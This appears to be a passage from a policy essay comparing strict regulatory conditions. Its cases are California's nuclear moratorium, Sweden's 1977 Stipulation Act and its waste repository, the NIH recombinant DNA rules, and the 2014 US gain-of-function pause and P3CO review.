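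AB 2647 also authorises state agencies to consider nuclear power in their long-term planning. Calderon complained that in 2021 the agencies had left it out of their models for a clean electricity system because of the moratorium. If so, the halt made it harder for California to estimate what it was losing because of the halt. *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the signing, quotes Calderon as saying the study would provide "the information to make a new choice". Even someone who expects another long wait has reason to want that information. The 1976 waste-disposal section sets no date by which anyone must reconsider the halt.

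### Storage while the repository is missing

Critics of the law point out that plants have kept storing spent fuel without a repository. A federal study quoted in the 1983 ruling warned that some reactors might have to close by the mid-1990s without more storage space. But a 1982 House report noted that none had yet closed for this reason, largely because utilities had expanded their storage. The industry group NEI says interim storage "continues to be safe, secure and regulated" by the NRC.

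California has accepted much more waste. Diablo Canyon started operating in the mid-1980s under its exemption, and in 2022 the legislature allowed its two reactors to run until 2029 and 2030. California utilities also own part of a nuclear plant near Phoenix, Arizona, which sends some of its electricity to the state. It is hard to argue that spent fuel is too dangerous to produce while buying electricity from plants that produce it. Defenders can reasonably answer that closing a working plant takes away power people already use, whereas refusing a new one only limits how much waste accumulates. But that answer implies that California will tolerate some waste without a repository when it needs the electricity.

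Utilities found room for their spent fuel, which is good evidence against the economic fear that the Supreme Court accepted as a reason for the halt. The full cost is still uncertain, though, and opponents of AB 2647 quoted the Court's remark that nobody can estimate disposal costs before the government chooses a method. On safety, the other reason for the halt, a few decades of storage show that solvent companies under close supervision can look after spent fuel, but not who will be looking after it in 500 years. Even the present standards are in dispute, and in November 2026 Representative Levin reintroduced a bill to strengthen them, according to The Coast News' *Levin reintroduces bill to tighten spent nuclear fuel storage standards* (2026).

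Critics also object that California put the burden of proof on companies that cannot meet it, since only the federal government can supply a repository. The law's defenders are right that the waste would exist no matter who was at fault. Still, a state would have less reason to refuse new reactors if companies offered storage that would last for decades and money to replace it. New Jersey's new condition asks for something similar, though it doesn't solve the long-term problem. In the 1970s, Sweden instead made new reactors conditional on a waste plan that their owners could develop themselves.

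## The view that hard conditions get safeguards built

Sweden's reactor owners could work on the safeguard they lacked, while California's utilities could only wait for theirs. People who favour hard conditions put great weight on this difference. They argue that a company will put good engineers on a safeguard if it can build the safeguard itself and earns nothing until it does. If the company is allowed to start without the safeguard, it will probably put off the work, because a safeguard costs money and brings in no revenue. The official who sets the condition has to be able to recognise a good safeguard, but doesn't need to know how to build one.

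Sweden in the early 1970s shows how easily a decision on nuclear waste can be put off. Elam and Sundqvist's *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (2007) describes a 1971 government report on spent fuel, which concluded that reprocessing and waste storage were a solution "which can be postponed" without risk to electricity production. This was true because a reactor can run without a waste site. Its owner therefore loses nothing by delaying one.

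Sceptics reply that a company can also win permission by getting officials to accept less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a permit is worth $1 billion. Building the safeguard costs $200 million and gives the company a 60% chance of the permit, for an average gain of $400 million after costs. Lobbying officials to accept what the company already has costs $20 million. If lobbying works half the time, the average gain is $480 million, so the company lobbies. If officials are firmer and lobbying works only 30% of the time, the average gain falls to $280 million, so the company builds the safeguard.

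Raising the value of the permit to $5,000 million makes building the safeguard the better choice even when lobbying works half the time. But if officials give way 70% of the time, the advantage of lobbying over building grows from $280 million to $680 million. A bigger reward therefore encourages the company to build the safeguard only if building is more likely than lobbying to win the permit. Real companies do both at once, and officials often have their own reasons for wanting the activity to go ahead.

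### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Sweden's 1976 election produced the first non-socialist government in 44 years. The new prime minister, Thorbjörn Fälldin of the Centre Party, had promised to stop the expansion of nuclear power, but his coalition partners, the Liberals and Conservatives, wanted more of it. According to *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, by the anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, the two parties refused to form a government with Fälldin's party until it agreed to let one finished reactor start. The Stipulation Act of April 1977 let the coalition avoid deciding for or against the other reactors by making their approval depend on how their waste would be handled.

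The Act covered any reactor whose owner had not applied for final approval by October 1976. An unofficial translation in KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) gives the two ways in which an owner could get permission to load fuel:

- have an adequate agreement for reprocessing the spent fuel, and demonstrate "how and where" an "absolutely safe" final storage of the resulting high-level waste could be achieved; or
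- demonstrate the same for spent fuel that nobody had reprocessed.

Both options required a demonstration, so an owner did not have to build a repository first. The wording suited both sides of the coalition because opponents of nuclear power could read "absolutely safe" as a standard no one would ever meet, while supporters could read it as an engineering problem. Folkkampanjen takes the first reading and thinks the Act should have stopped further reactors.

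The owners had a lot to gain from solving the problem. Elam and Sundqvist count six reactors in operation at the time, four under construction and three planned. Finished reactors soon stood idle because they lacked permission. Four utilities, including the state power board, set up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish words for nuclear fuel safety. About 450 scientists and technicians worked on it for nine months and wrote more than 60 technical reports.

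Their plan, KBS-1, began with reprocessing. *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants* (Johansson and Steen, 1978), a review of the first application, reports that the owners had contracts with the French state company COGEMA to reprocess Swedish fuel at La Hague. The plan assumed that the resulting high-level liquid waste would be turned into glass. The plan was to seal the glass in canisters of lead and titanium, surround them with bentonite clay, and put them 500 metres down in bedrock. The metal, clay and rock were separate barriers, so a failure in one would not by itself release the waste.

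The Act appears to have influenced the plan's speed and detail more than its basic idea. Elam and Sundqvist note that KBS-1 closely resembled a concept that a government committee had published a year earlier. But that committee had taken four years, and the industry produced a much more detailed plan in nine months once its reactors depended on it. Working so fast left weaknesses in the plan. *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, an article in the journal Environment, criticised its reliance on uncertain data, and Folkkampanjen complained that it did not explain what would happen to the plutonium that reprocessing separates from the fuel.

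### The rock at Sternö

The first test was the Ringhals 3 reactor. Johansson and Steen reported that by September 1978 it had its approvals under the atomic energy and radiation protection laws and lacked only the government's decision on the Stipulation Act. Meanwhile, reviewers in Sweden and abroad had criticised KBS-1 on many points. According to Folkkampanjen, the most serious criticism was that no known bedrock met KBS-1's own requirements.

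On 29 September the cabinet formally rejected the application but accepted everything in it except the evidence about the rock. Gösta Bohman, the Conservative leader, told journalists that the new reactors were 99% ready to start. Centre Party members accused Fälldin of giving in, and the coalition broke up. Folkkampanjen says that Liberal and Conservative politicians secretly worked out the decision with someone from the KBS project. That allegation comes from a committed opponent, but the political damage is not in doubt, since Elam and Sundqvist also say that nuclear power brought the coalition down.

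The cabinet had left it to the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, known as SKI, to decide whether the rock was suitable. SKI had no geologists of its own and appointed eight to supervise more drilling. Seven of them concluded that the test holes at Sternö, in southern Sweden, showed the rock to be unsuitable. SKI's board, made up mostly of politicians, nevertheless ruled by majority that KBS-1 satisfied the Act. It approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled, and critics called the missing holes "political boreholes". *Model or Muddle?*, a scholarly chapter critical of Swedish waste policy, argues that the board chose this area because the plan needed rock without cracks, and without drilling nobody had found any there.

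The board argued that the importance of the rock "must not be exaggerated" if the other barriers worked. A good canister can indeed make up for mediocre rock, and later Swedish plans relied heavily on the canister and the clay. But KBS-1 had claimed crack-free rock, and the board gave up that claim only after the drilling had gone badly. If the owners had proposed cracked rock from the start, reviewers would have had reason to examine the canister much more closely.

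A Liberal minority government approved KBS-1 in June 1979. Folkkampanjen describes this as a change from "safe" to "safe enough", though it concedes that the government broke no law, because the Act let the government decide what was safe. Elam and Sundqvist, in less partisan terms, describe a wider problem in which experts disagreed, the public did not trust them, and politicians looked for the "right" expert to support the policy they already preferred.

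The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania persuaded Sweden's parties to hold a referendum on nuclear power. In March 1980, 58% of voters supported fuelling six more reactors, according to Elam and Sundqvist. *Model or Muddle?* argues that the ballot offered no clear choice between yes and no. Parliament capped the programme at 12 reactors, to close by 2010.

All six reactors received permission to load fuel. According to Folkkampanjen's list, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1 received it on the basis of KBS-1 in 1979, and Forsmark 2 and Ringhals 4 later. Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 received permission in June 1984 on the basis of a revised plan, KBS-3. The Act had therefore stopped new reactors for about 26 months before the first approval, while finished plants waited, so it was a short de facto moratorium.

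Sweden soon gave up the plan that had ended the halt. *Model or Muddle?* says that by 1980 neither the industry nor the government intended to reprocess spent fuel, partly because reprocessing cost more than burying the fuel directly. Persson (2014), in *The Division of Responsibilities between the State and Power Companies*, dates the new policy to 1982. By either date, Sweden abandoned reprocessing, the first step of the waste plan, within about three years of the plan's approval. The owners had already used that plan to win permission for four reactors.

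### From KBS-3 to a building permit

The owners had prepared for direct burial in 1978 with a second plan, KBS-2, which used copper instead of titanium for the canister. The government consulted fewer critics on it. Folkkampanjen counts 23 foreign bodies in the KBS-1 review and six in the KBS-2 review, and says many of the harshest critics were missing from the second. KBS-3 followed in 1983 with a fuller account of long-term safety.

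In 1984 the Act on Nuclear Activities replaced the Stipulation Act. Folkkampanjen calls the new law "meek", and it did drop the requirement to demonstrate absolute safety. Persson, writing for the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, lists what reactor owners must do instead. They must run a joint research programme on every stage of waste disposal, plan it at least six years ahead, and submit it every three years to the government, which may attach conditions. They also pay a fee on the electricity they produce into a state fund for waste and dismantling, and they remain responsible until the repository is finally sealed.

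The old law gave the government its greatest leverage just before a reactor started, when the owner most wanted approval. The new law set a lower standard but gave officials a reason to revisit the question throughout a reactor's life. In 1987 parliament banned licences for new reactors, and the ban lasted until 2011, so the prospect of building another reactor cannot have been the incentive for most of the years in which Sweden developed its repository.

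SKB, the waste company that the reactor owners created, spent the 1980s looking for the best rock in the country, until local protests against its test drilling forced it to stop. In 1992 it asked for volunteers instead, settling for rock that was good enough. Eight municipalities hosted preliminary studies, and two that already had nuclear plants, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, went on to full site investigations. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 and applied for a licence in March 2011. *Model or Muddle?* says that SKB chose the site mainly because the rock there had fewer large cracks, although its experiments with copper and clay had taken place in the rock near Oskarshamn.

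By then the canister was in dispute. From 2007, researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published evidence that water corrodes copper even without oxygen gas. SKB's safety case assumed that copper corrodes very slowly in those conditions. SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* reports that in January 2018 the radiation safety regulator recommended a licence, but the Land and Environmental Court wanted more documentation on the canisters. The court called the company's investigation thorough, "but uncertainties about the canister remain" (Land and Environmental Court, 2018).

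The government gave its permission on 27 January 2022. The law firm Lindahl describes a repository with 500 tunnels, 500 metres down, for 12,000 tonnes of fuel in 6,000 copper canisters. Filling it will take about 70 years, and the firm says the method still needs more research and development. In October 2024 a court allowed construction to begin, according to AFP's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site* (2024). In December 2025 SKB was still developing the design of all the barriers and ways to manufacture them on an industrial scale.

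The 2022 permit came almost 45 years after the Stipulation Act and 38 years after the last of the six reactors got permission to load fuel. Still, Sweden, unlike the United States, has a site and a permitted design. Space War's *Sweden approves plan to bury nuclear waste* reports that Finland is also using the method, at its Onkalo repository. Supporters of hard conditions can fairly point out that this work goes back to the KBS project of 1977.

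They have more trouble showing that the condition was the main cause. Even *Model or Muddle?* acknowledges Sweden's results, but it attributes them largely to a system in which the industry pays and the government controls the money. A fair test would compare Sweden with a country whose reactor owners paid into a similar fund and ran similar research but never had to produce a waste plan before starting a reactor.

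### Weakened bacteria

American biologists also faced a hard condition in the same years. Recombinant DNA work joins DNA from different sources and puts it into a living cell, usually a bacterium. In the early 1970s scientists worried that such bacteria might escape and harm people, and they agreed to hold off on some experiments until there were rules. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued rules for the research it supported (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*, 1976). Other federal funders adopted them and most industries chose to comply, according to Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

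Some experiments required both a secure laboratory and a "host-vector system" that would do badly outside it. The host is the bacterium, and the vector is the small carrier that takes the new DNA into it. For one such system, NIH's *Appendix I*, from a later version of the rules, allows no more than one in 100 million carrier particles to perpetuate the inserted DNA under conditions designed to resemble the natural environment. The NIH director must certify a system before it counts as meeting the standard.

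As in Sweden, the people who wanted permission could make the safeguard themselves, and they did. *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (Betlach, 2002), an oral history from one of the leading groups at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), covers the development of vectors, their approval and certification, and quarrels over sharing them with colleagues. The quarrels are understandable because a certified vector allowed experiments that rival laboratories also wanted to do, which gave an advantage to whoever had one first.

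Waiting for certification could set researchers back for the same reason. On 1 March 1977, researchers at UCSF learned that they had broken the rules by using an uncertified vector to copy the rat gene for insulin. NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved the vector in mid-January, but the director had not yet certified it. The group destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. Another researcher at UCSF had used the same vector for the rat growth hormone gene.

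The breach became public that autumn. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard. It also reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised what had happened, which is hard to reconcile with the 18 days in between. Other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under such strict rules when a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar work.

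A committee had already looked at the vector, so the incident is weak evidence that anyone was in danger, but it is better evidence about incentives. When a condition is hard to meet and the reward is large, people have a reason to proceed without permission, as well as a reason to invent safeguards or lobby. Laboratories can proceed without permission far more easily than power companies, since nobody can start a nuclear reactor in secret. Even a careless laboratory that does so by mistake gains an advantage over competitors who wait. By the late 1970s, according to Yi (2025), complaints about how regulation and academic patents affected scientific competition were increasingly overshadowing the concern about biosafety.

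NIH relaxed the condition in January 1979 with revised guidelines that greatly eased containment for work with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. The archive note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, a record left by the NIH director of the time, attributes the change to a growing realisation that putting foreign DNA into K-12 did not create the environmental hazards scientists had feared.

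The scientists who reached this view also wanted to do the experiments, so their judgement deserves some suspicion. Roy Curtiss is more persuasive than most because he had first argued for caution and had less to gain, at least in reputation, from calling the experiments safe. According to the National Library of Medicine, he had supported the voluntary moratorium and sat on the committee that assessed the risks, but came to regard K-12 experiments as harmless and called for easier rules.

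In the more than four decades since, NIH has loosened its rules further instead of restoring the strict ones. Most research with K-12 is now exempt from the guidelines, according to UC Riverside's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines Guidance*. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards, including natural disease-causing organisms, while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The comment period closed on 19 October.

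### Was the safeguard supplied, or the standard lowered?

Each condition survived in its original form for less than three years before officials either declared it met or eased it.

| | Stipulation Act | NIH guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A demonstration of how and where waste could be stored with absolute safety | A certified host and vector for some experiments |
| What applicants supplied | A design and a proposed site | Working organisms |
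| Evidence that followed | Seven of eight geologists thought the test site unsuitable | Scientists came to see K-12 work as less hazardous than they had feared |
| What officials did | Ruled that the design met the condition | Eased the condition |
| Time from the rule to that decision | About 26 months | About 31 months |

In the American case, biologists supplied the safeguard, and NIH later lowered the standard because the danger looked smaller. The Swedish owners supplied real engineering, but the government accepted it as absolutely safe even though its own specialists doubted an essential part. The sceptics have the stronger argument about the rock, but the Swedish case supports the view that a hard condition can make an industry work seriously on a neglected problem.

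The two outcomes can look alike from outside because the activity goes ahead in both. Reviewers can tell them apart by writing down, before the applicant's results arrive, what would count as failure. KBS-1 described the rock it needed. The geologists did not find it, and the board then decided that the rock mattered less. If reviewers change the test after seeing the results, they have probably lowered the standard, even if their new reasoning is sound.

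Another test is whether the evidence concerns the danger or the safeguard. NIH learned that strong containment was less necessary for E. coli K-12, and it published new rules that anyone could compare with the old ones and criticise. Sweden's government had no new evidence in 1979 that nuclear waste was less dangerous. The words "absolutely safe" stayed in the statute for another five years, so nobody could tell from the law that the standard had changed.

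The Swedish court that examined the canisters in 2018 had nothing to gain from either answer, since the reactors had been running for decades and no new plant depended on its ruling. It still found uncertainties in the plan after more than 30 years of further research, so it is hard to believe that anyone could have demonstrated absolute safety in nine months in 1977.

A standard leaves much more room for pressure when nobody can test directly whether it has been met. Laboratories can count how many carrier particles perpetuate the inserted DNA and repeat each other's counts. But nobody can run a trial of a repository that has to isolate waste for at least 100,000 years, so someone must eventually decide from models, short experiments and judgement. In 1979, SKI's board and the Swedish cabinet made that decision while finished reactors stood idle.

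## What the 2014 gain-of-function pause and P3CO review stopped

The United States paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014 and replaced the pause in December 2017 with a review known as P3CO. The research these policies stopped is harder to count than Sweden's idle reactors, because a virologist can give up an idea before writing it down, and an experiment that nobody classifies as dangerous goes ahead as ordinary science. The official numbers are small. The pause applied to 21 projects, and the P3CO review group considered four between 2018 and 2024. Some people conclude that the rules almost ended a line of research, and others that the rules missed most of the work they were meant for.

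### Why the government paused funding

The debate began in 2011 with two bird flu projects that had produced H5N1 viruses able to spread between mammals through the air. At first people argued mostly about whether to publish the work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on research that others could misuse. It recommended against publishing the two papers and later reversed itself, NIH's former head of science policy said in Senate testimony (Wolinetz, 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). Flu researchers voluntarily suspended some H5N1 experiments in 2012. The US health department (HHS) then wrote a framework for deciding which experiments of this kind to fund (NSABB, 2016).

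Two years later, accidents in government laboratories reopened the question. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them. In July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found live smallpox virus in a cold room, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both made it harder to argue that a good laboratory could be trusted with a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous.

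The White House announced the pause on 17 October 2014. The government would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them by the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). Scientists could still study natural strains unless the tests were likely to strengthen them. In a November FAQ, officials said the pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, but not computer models or work on isolated genes (U.S. Government, 2014).

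The pause was weaker for work already under way. The government stopped the relevant work under its contracts but asked researchers with grants to stop voluntarily, and encouraged scientists without federal funding to do the same. Grant holders' choice was limited, however, because NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards.

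NIH kept accepting applications during the pause. Reviewers who noticed possible gain-of-function work recorded it in a note that did not affect the application's score, and NIH staff then decided whether the pause applied. If it did, the staff could suggest other experiments. A laboratory could therefore lose an experiment and keep its grant, so a list of cancelled grants would miss much of what the pause stopped.

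The head of a funding agency could exempt a project from the pause by determining in writing that it was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Researchers could request an exemption, but they had to persuade their programme officer before the request went any higher.

### How many projects the pause caught

NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the lead scientists to ask whether it did. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 letters to 14 institutions. The total later rose to 21, according to both GAO and NIH's director, Francis Collins.

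When the pause ended, Collins told reporters that ten of the 21 had eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Wolinetz told the Senate that the exempted work included early studies to develop animal models for MERS. The case for urgency was unusually strong because MERS had first appeared in people only in 2012 and killed about 35% of those it infected.

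That left 11 projects. HHS has published what later happened to two of them, which ktheir awards but used the money for research outside the pause. Officials had still not decided what to do about a handful of influenza and MERS studies as the pause ended, according to *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*, a news clipping from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The figure of 21 also does not show how many new applicants NIH staff steered towards safer experiments during the pause.

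### Thirty-eight months instead of twelve

The government had planned to spend six months getting advice and three writing a policy, but NSABB took 19 months to produce its recommendations. The review included six public NSABB meetings, two National Academies symposia, and an 1,100-page risk and benefit study by an outside contractor. Applicants could do nothing to shorten the pause, which would end only when the government adopted a new policy.

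The board spent much of that time deciding which experiments to worry about. A draft discussed in January 2016, which NSABB (2016) summarises, singled out research that could produce a pathogen that was highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. By May the board had dropped resistance as a separate requirement, though its definition still referred to "uncontrollable spread". It considered banning some kinds of study outright but chose to rely on general principles.

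According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), its members voted unanimously on 24 May 2016 to send their report to the government. They recommended an extra review before anyone funded such work. They also wanted the government to find ways to oversee it regardless of who funded it, because an accident in a private laboratory would be just as dangerous.

In January 2017, days before a change of president, the White House issued guidance for federal departments to set up their own reviews and apply eight principles. A department could lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable review (Wolinetz, 2017, *Update on Federal Policy Development for Gain-of-Function Research*). HHS adopted its review, the P3CO framework, on 19 December 2017, and NIH ended its pause that day.

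HHS took 11 months to adopt criteria that closely followed the White House's list. It had to write procedures and answer to a new administration, which may explain some of the delay. The long public debate was over by then, and researchers were waiting for HHS to set up a review whose standards already existed.

### What P3CO required

P3CO covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or virulent and that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It excluded natural strains, surveillance, and vaccine development and production.

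P3CO could apply to any pathogen, while the pause had covered only influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. But modestly increasing the virulence of a mild flu virus would have fallen under the pause and probably not under P3CO, because the resulting virus might still be mild.

HHS set eight criteria for approval:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
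3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective and safer method would answer the same question.
5. The scientists and their institution have shown that they can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents.
6. They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets officials manage the risks throughout the project.
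8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion requires the pathogen to be a plausible threat, which looks odd in a safety rule. NSABB's version, which required that the pathogen could arise naturally, makes the purpose clearer. It limited the work to pathogens that scientists would have a reason to study, since creating one that nature would never produce would add a danger and teach them little about real outbreaks.

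An applicant could realistically meet these criteria, unlike Sweden's demand for "absolutely safe" storage. Critics thought they were too easy to meet. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained that the third did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, objected that scientists automatically meet the fourth if they ask a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer, even if safer research on a related question would do more for public health. NSABB had seen this ambiguity in 2016 and deliberately chose the words "the same question".

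Outside scientists first judged a proposal's merit. The funding agency then decided whether the work fell under P3CO. If it did, the agency sent the proposal to a departmental review group with an analysis of risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. The group, which included specialists in biosafety, security, law and ethics, advised the agency. The agency made the final decision, added any safety conditions to the award, and reported its actions to the group and the White House science office. The group could review only proposals the agency sent it, and it could not overrule the agency's decisions.

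### The four reviews

The table follows HHS's *Research Reviews*, the department's current account.

| Referred | Project | Review group's finding | What happened to the enhanced-pathogen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded in 2019 |
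| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Not funded, though the rest of the project was |
| 2024 | Not public | Not acceptable as proposed | Not funded, nor was the rest of the project |

The two projects referred in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost their gain-of-function funding in the pause. They got it back more than four years later, over a year after the pause officially ended. NIH's support for one of them ran out in August 2020.

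HHS has given two accounts of the 2019 project. In an earlier version of its web page, it said the review group had found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with further safeguards. It said the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most such research, then decided to spend the money on other methods. GAO gave a similar account in 2023. On the current page, HHS says the group found the enhanced-pathogen parts unacceptable "as proposed".

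Both accounts could be accurate if the group rejected the original plan but would have accepted some of it with more safeguards. However, they suggest different answers about who stopped the work. In the earlier account, the scientists could have satisfied the reviewers, but the funder still preferred to avoid the experiments.

Counting applications, decisions and approvals gives a mixed result:

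| | Waiting | Decisions | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 to 2017 | 21 | At least 10 | 10 |
| P3CO, projects left over from the pause | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| P3CO, projects referred in 2019 and 2024 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The pause was only partial, since exemptions released nearly half the projects. P3CO approved half the projects it received, as a strict review might, but both approvals went to projects that NIH had first supported before the pause. No other enhanced-pathogen work won funding through P3CO. The two refusals are too few to show that the reviewers had become stricter, since a group that approved half of all projects would refuse two in a row a quarter of the time.

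### The case that the rules stopped a field

People who consider the pause a near-total halt can point out that 11 of the 21 paused projects received no exemption, that the two of those known to have resumed waited more than four years, and that P3CO review released no others. They also argue that the pause discouraged scientists whose work it did not cover.

Two people at NSABB's May 2016 meeting described this effect. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that had interviewed researchers for the risk and benefit study, said many had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, worried that the uncertainty had spread well beyond the affected laboratories and might have put young scientists off the field. Neither man gave figures, and Stanley supported the research, but Ritterson was well placed to know because his firm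 had conducted the interviews.

The way the pause worked makes their account plausible. A scientist who was unsure could ask the funding agency, but asking took time and might draw attention to the project, so it was often easier to choose another experiment. For a young researcher who needed results within a few years, even a small chance of a long delay would be a good reason to study something else.

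Collins thought the rules had changed little. He said NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function work during the pause, and called P3CO "just a way of regularizing the process". That fairly describes the ten exempted projects, but it is less convincing for the others and for anyone who had dropped an experiment without applying for an exemption.

### The case that risky work never reached the review

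GAO's 2023 audit supports the opposite complaint, that the review could miss risky research. HHS's review group could examine only what a funding agency sent it. Agencies had to refer work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had never defined that phrase. One expert told the auditors that some people might take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain.

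HHS and CDC officials admitted that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials said it was clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance for applying it. In that guidance, NIAID told staff to refer doubtful cases, which is some evidence that referrals were few because little work met the definition. GAO still concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing all the research it should review, and recommended a clear standard. HHS had not adopted one by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

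GAO also criticised the secrecy of the reviews. HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that unfunded proposals contain scientists' private ideas. GAO accepted that some details were sensitive but thought HHS could safely publish more, including the kinds of expertise in the review group. Without that information, GAO could not fully judge whether the group had the right experts.

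NSABB (2023) criticised both the definition and its application. It warned that focusing on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent "could result in overlooking some research" on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The board wanted oversight to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

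COVID-19 shows why the word "highly" matters. According to one estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, 1.1% of known American cases ended in death, compared with about 10% for SARS. A strict reader might say that a virus with a 1.1% fatality rate is not highly virulent, even though COVID-19 caused a pandemic. GAO used the COVID-19 virus as an example of a pandemic pathogen, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to classify a new virus before any outbreak.

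P3CO also applied only to research funded by HHS. The White House guidance had gone to every department that might fund such work, but the Congressional Research Service found that only HHS had set up a review. Private laboratories remained exempt, although NSABB had recommended in 2016 that they be covered.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented dispute over the pause concerns a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 28 May 2016, NIAID (2016) wrote to EcoHealth that the grant might include work subject to the pause. EcoHealth's partners had combined parts of different bat viruses in September 2015, and the group now planned to test the resulting viruses and make more.

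Emails obtained by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know show how NIH reached its decision. EcoHealth's head, Peter Daszak, argued that the pause did not apply because the viruses resembled SARS but were not SARS, and because nobody had shown that the main one could infect people. He promised to stop if the new viruses became more harmful. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, a NIAID programme officer sent a summary to more than a dozen colleagues and asked whether they had concerns. One branch chief agreed that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered", and several others said they had no concerns.

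On 7 July, 40 days after the first letter, NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply, but that it had to stop and report at once if the viruses grew beyond a set limit. EcoHealth later disclosed that one of the viruses had been more infectious in mice carrying human genes than the original virus, and had at times exceeded the limit. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, citing EcoHealth's failure to stop and report promptly as well as its weak oversight of the work. The viruses in these experiments were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it.

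Ebright says NIH clearly violated the pause. Others argue that the research did not enhance transmissibility, because the original virus could already infect human cells. That argument is somewhat at odds with Daszak's reassurance in 2016 that nobody had shown the original virus could infect people, although a virus that infects cells in a laboratory may not be able to infect a person.

A violation of the pause is hard to prove. The pause covered "SARS viruses" without saying whether that included close relatives, and the funding agency decided doubtful cases. The test was what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand, so a bad result does not show that their forecast was unreasonable. But the emails are strong evidence that the officials' review was weak. The officials relied heavily on assurances from the organisation seeking the funding, and Daszak's letter did not mention a recent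 finding that viruses of this type could infect people directly.

NIH also concluded that the grant did not fall under P3CO, so it never reached the departmental reviewers. A critic who thinks it should have will regard the count of four reviews as evidence of a failure to refer projects, while someone who accepts NIH's reading will see it as evidence of a sensible rule that left ordinary virology alone. The two readings of the pause and P3CO are compatible, because the rules were severe for the few projects that officials classified as gain-of-function and had no direct effect on work they classified as something else.

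### Missing numbers

According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS did not publish how many projects agencies referred to P3CO and then withdrew. The tally of four reviews also excludes proposals that scientists rewrote to avoid a referral. Some of those changes would have been a success for the policy, because the scientist found a safer way to answer the same question, while others would have kept scientists from learning something useful. Only someone who had seen both versions of a proposal could tell which kind of change had been made.

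NIAID's internal committee is the most likely source of better figures. It decided which proposals to refer, so it could report how many it considered, how many it did not refer, and why, without revealing anyone's research plans. If it examined hundreds of borderline proposals and referred four, critics would have good reason to ask about the rest. A total of five or six would instead suggest that few scientists were proposing such work.

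Even that would not reveal the proposals nobody wrote. Researchers might get a rough estimate of their number by comparing applications to study influenza, MERS and SARS viruses before and after October 2014 with applications to study respiratory viruses that the pause did not cover. A sharp fall in the paused group alone would support Ritterson and Stanley. The effect of the pause would still be hard to separate from that of the controversy that led to it, since some flu researchers had already voluntarily suspended experiments in 2012.

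## The gain-of-function suspension of 2025 and 2026

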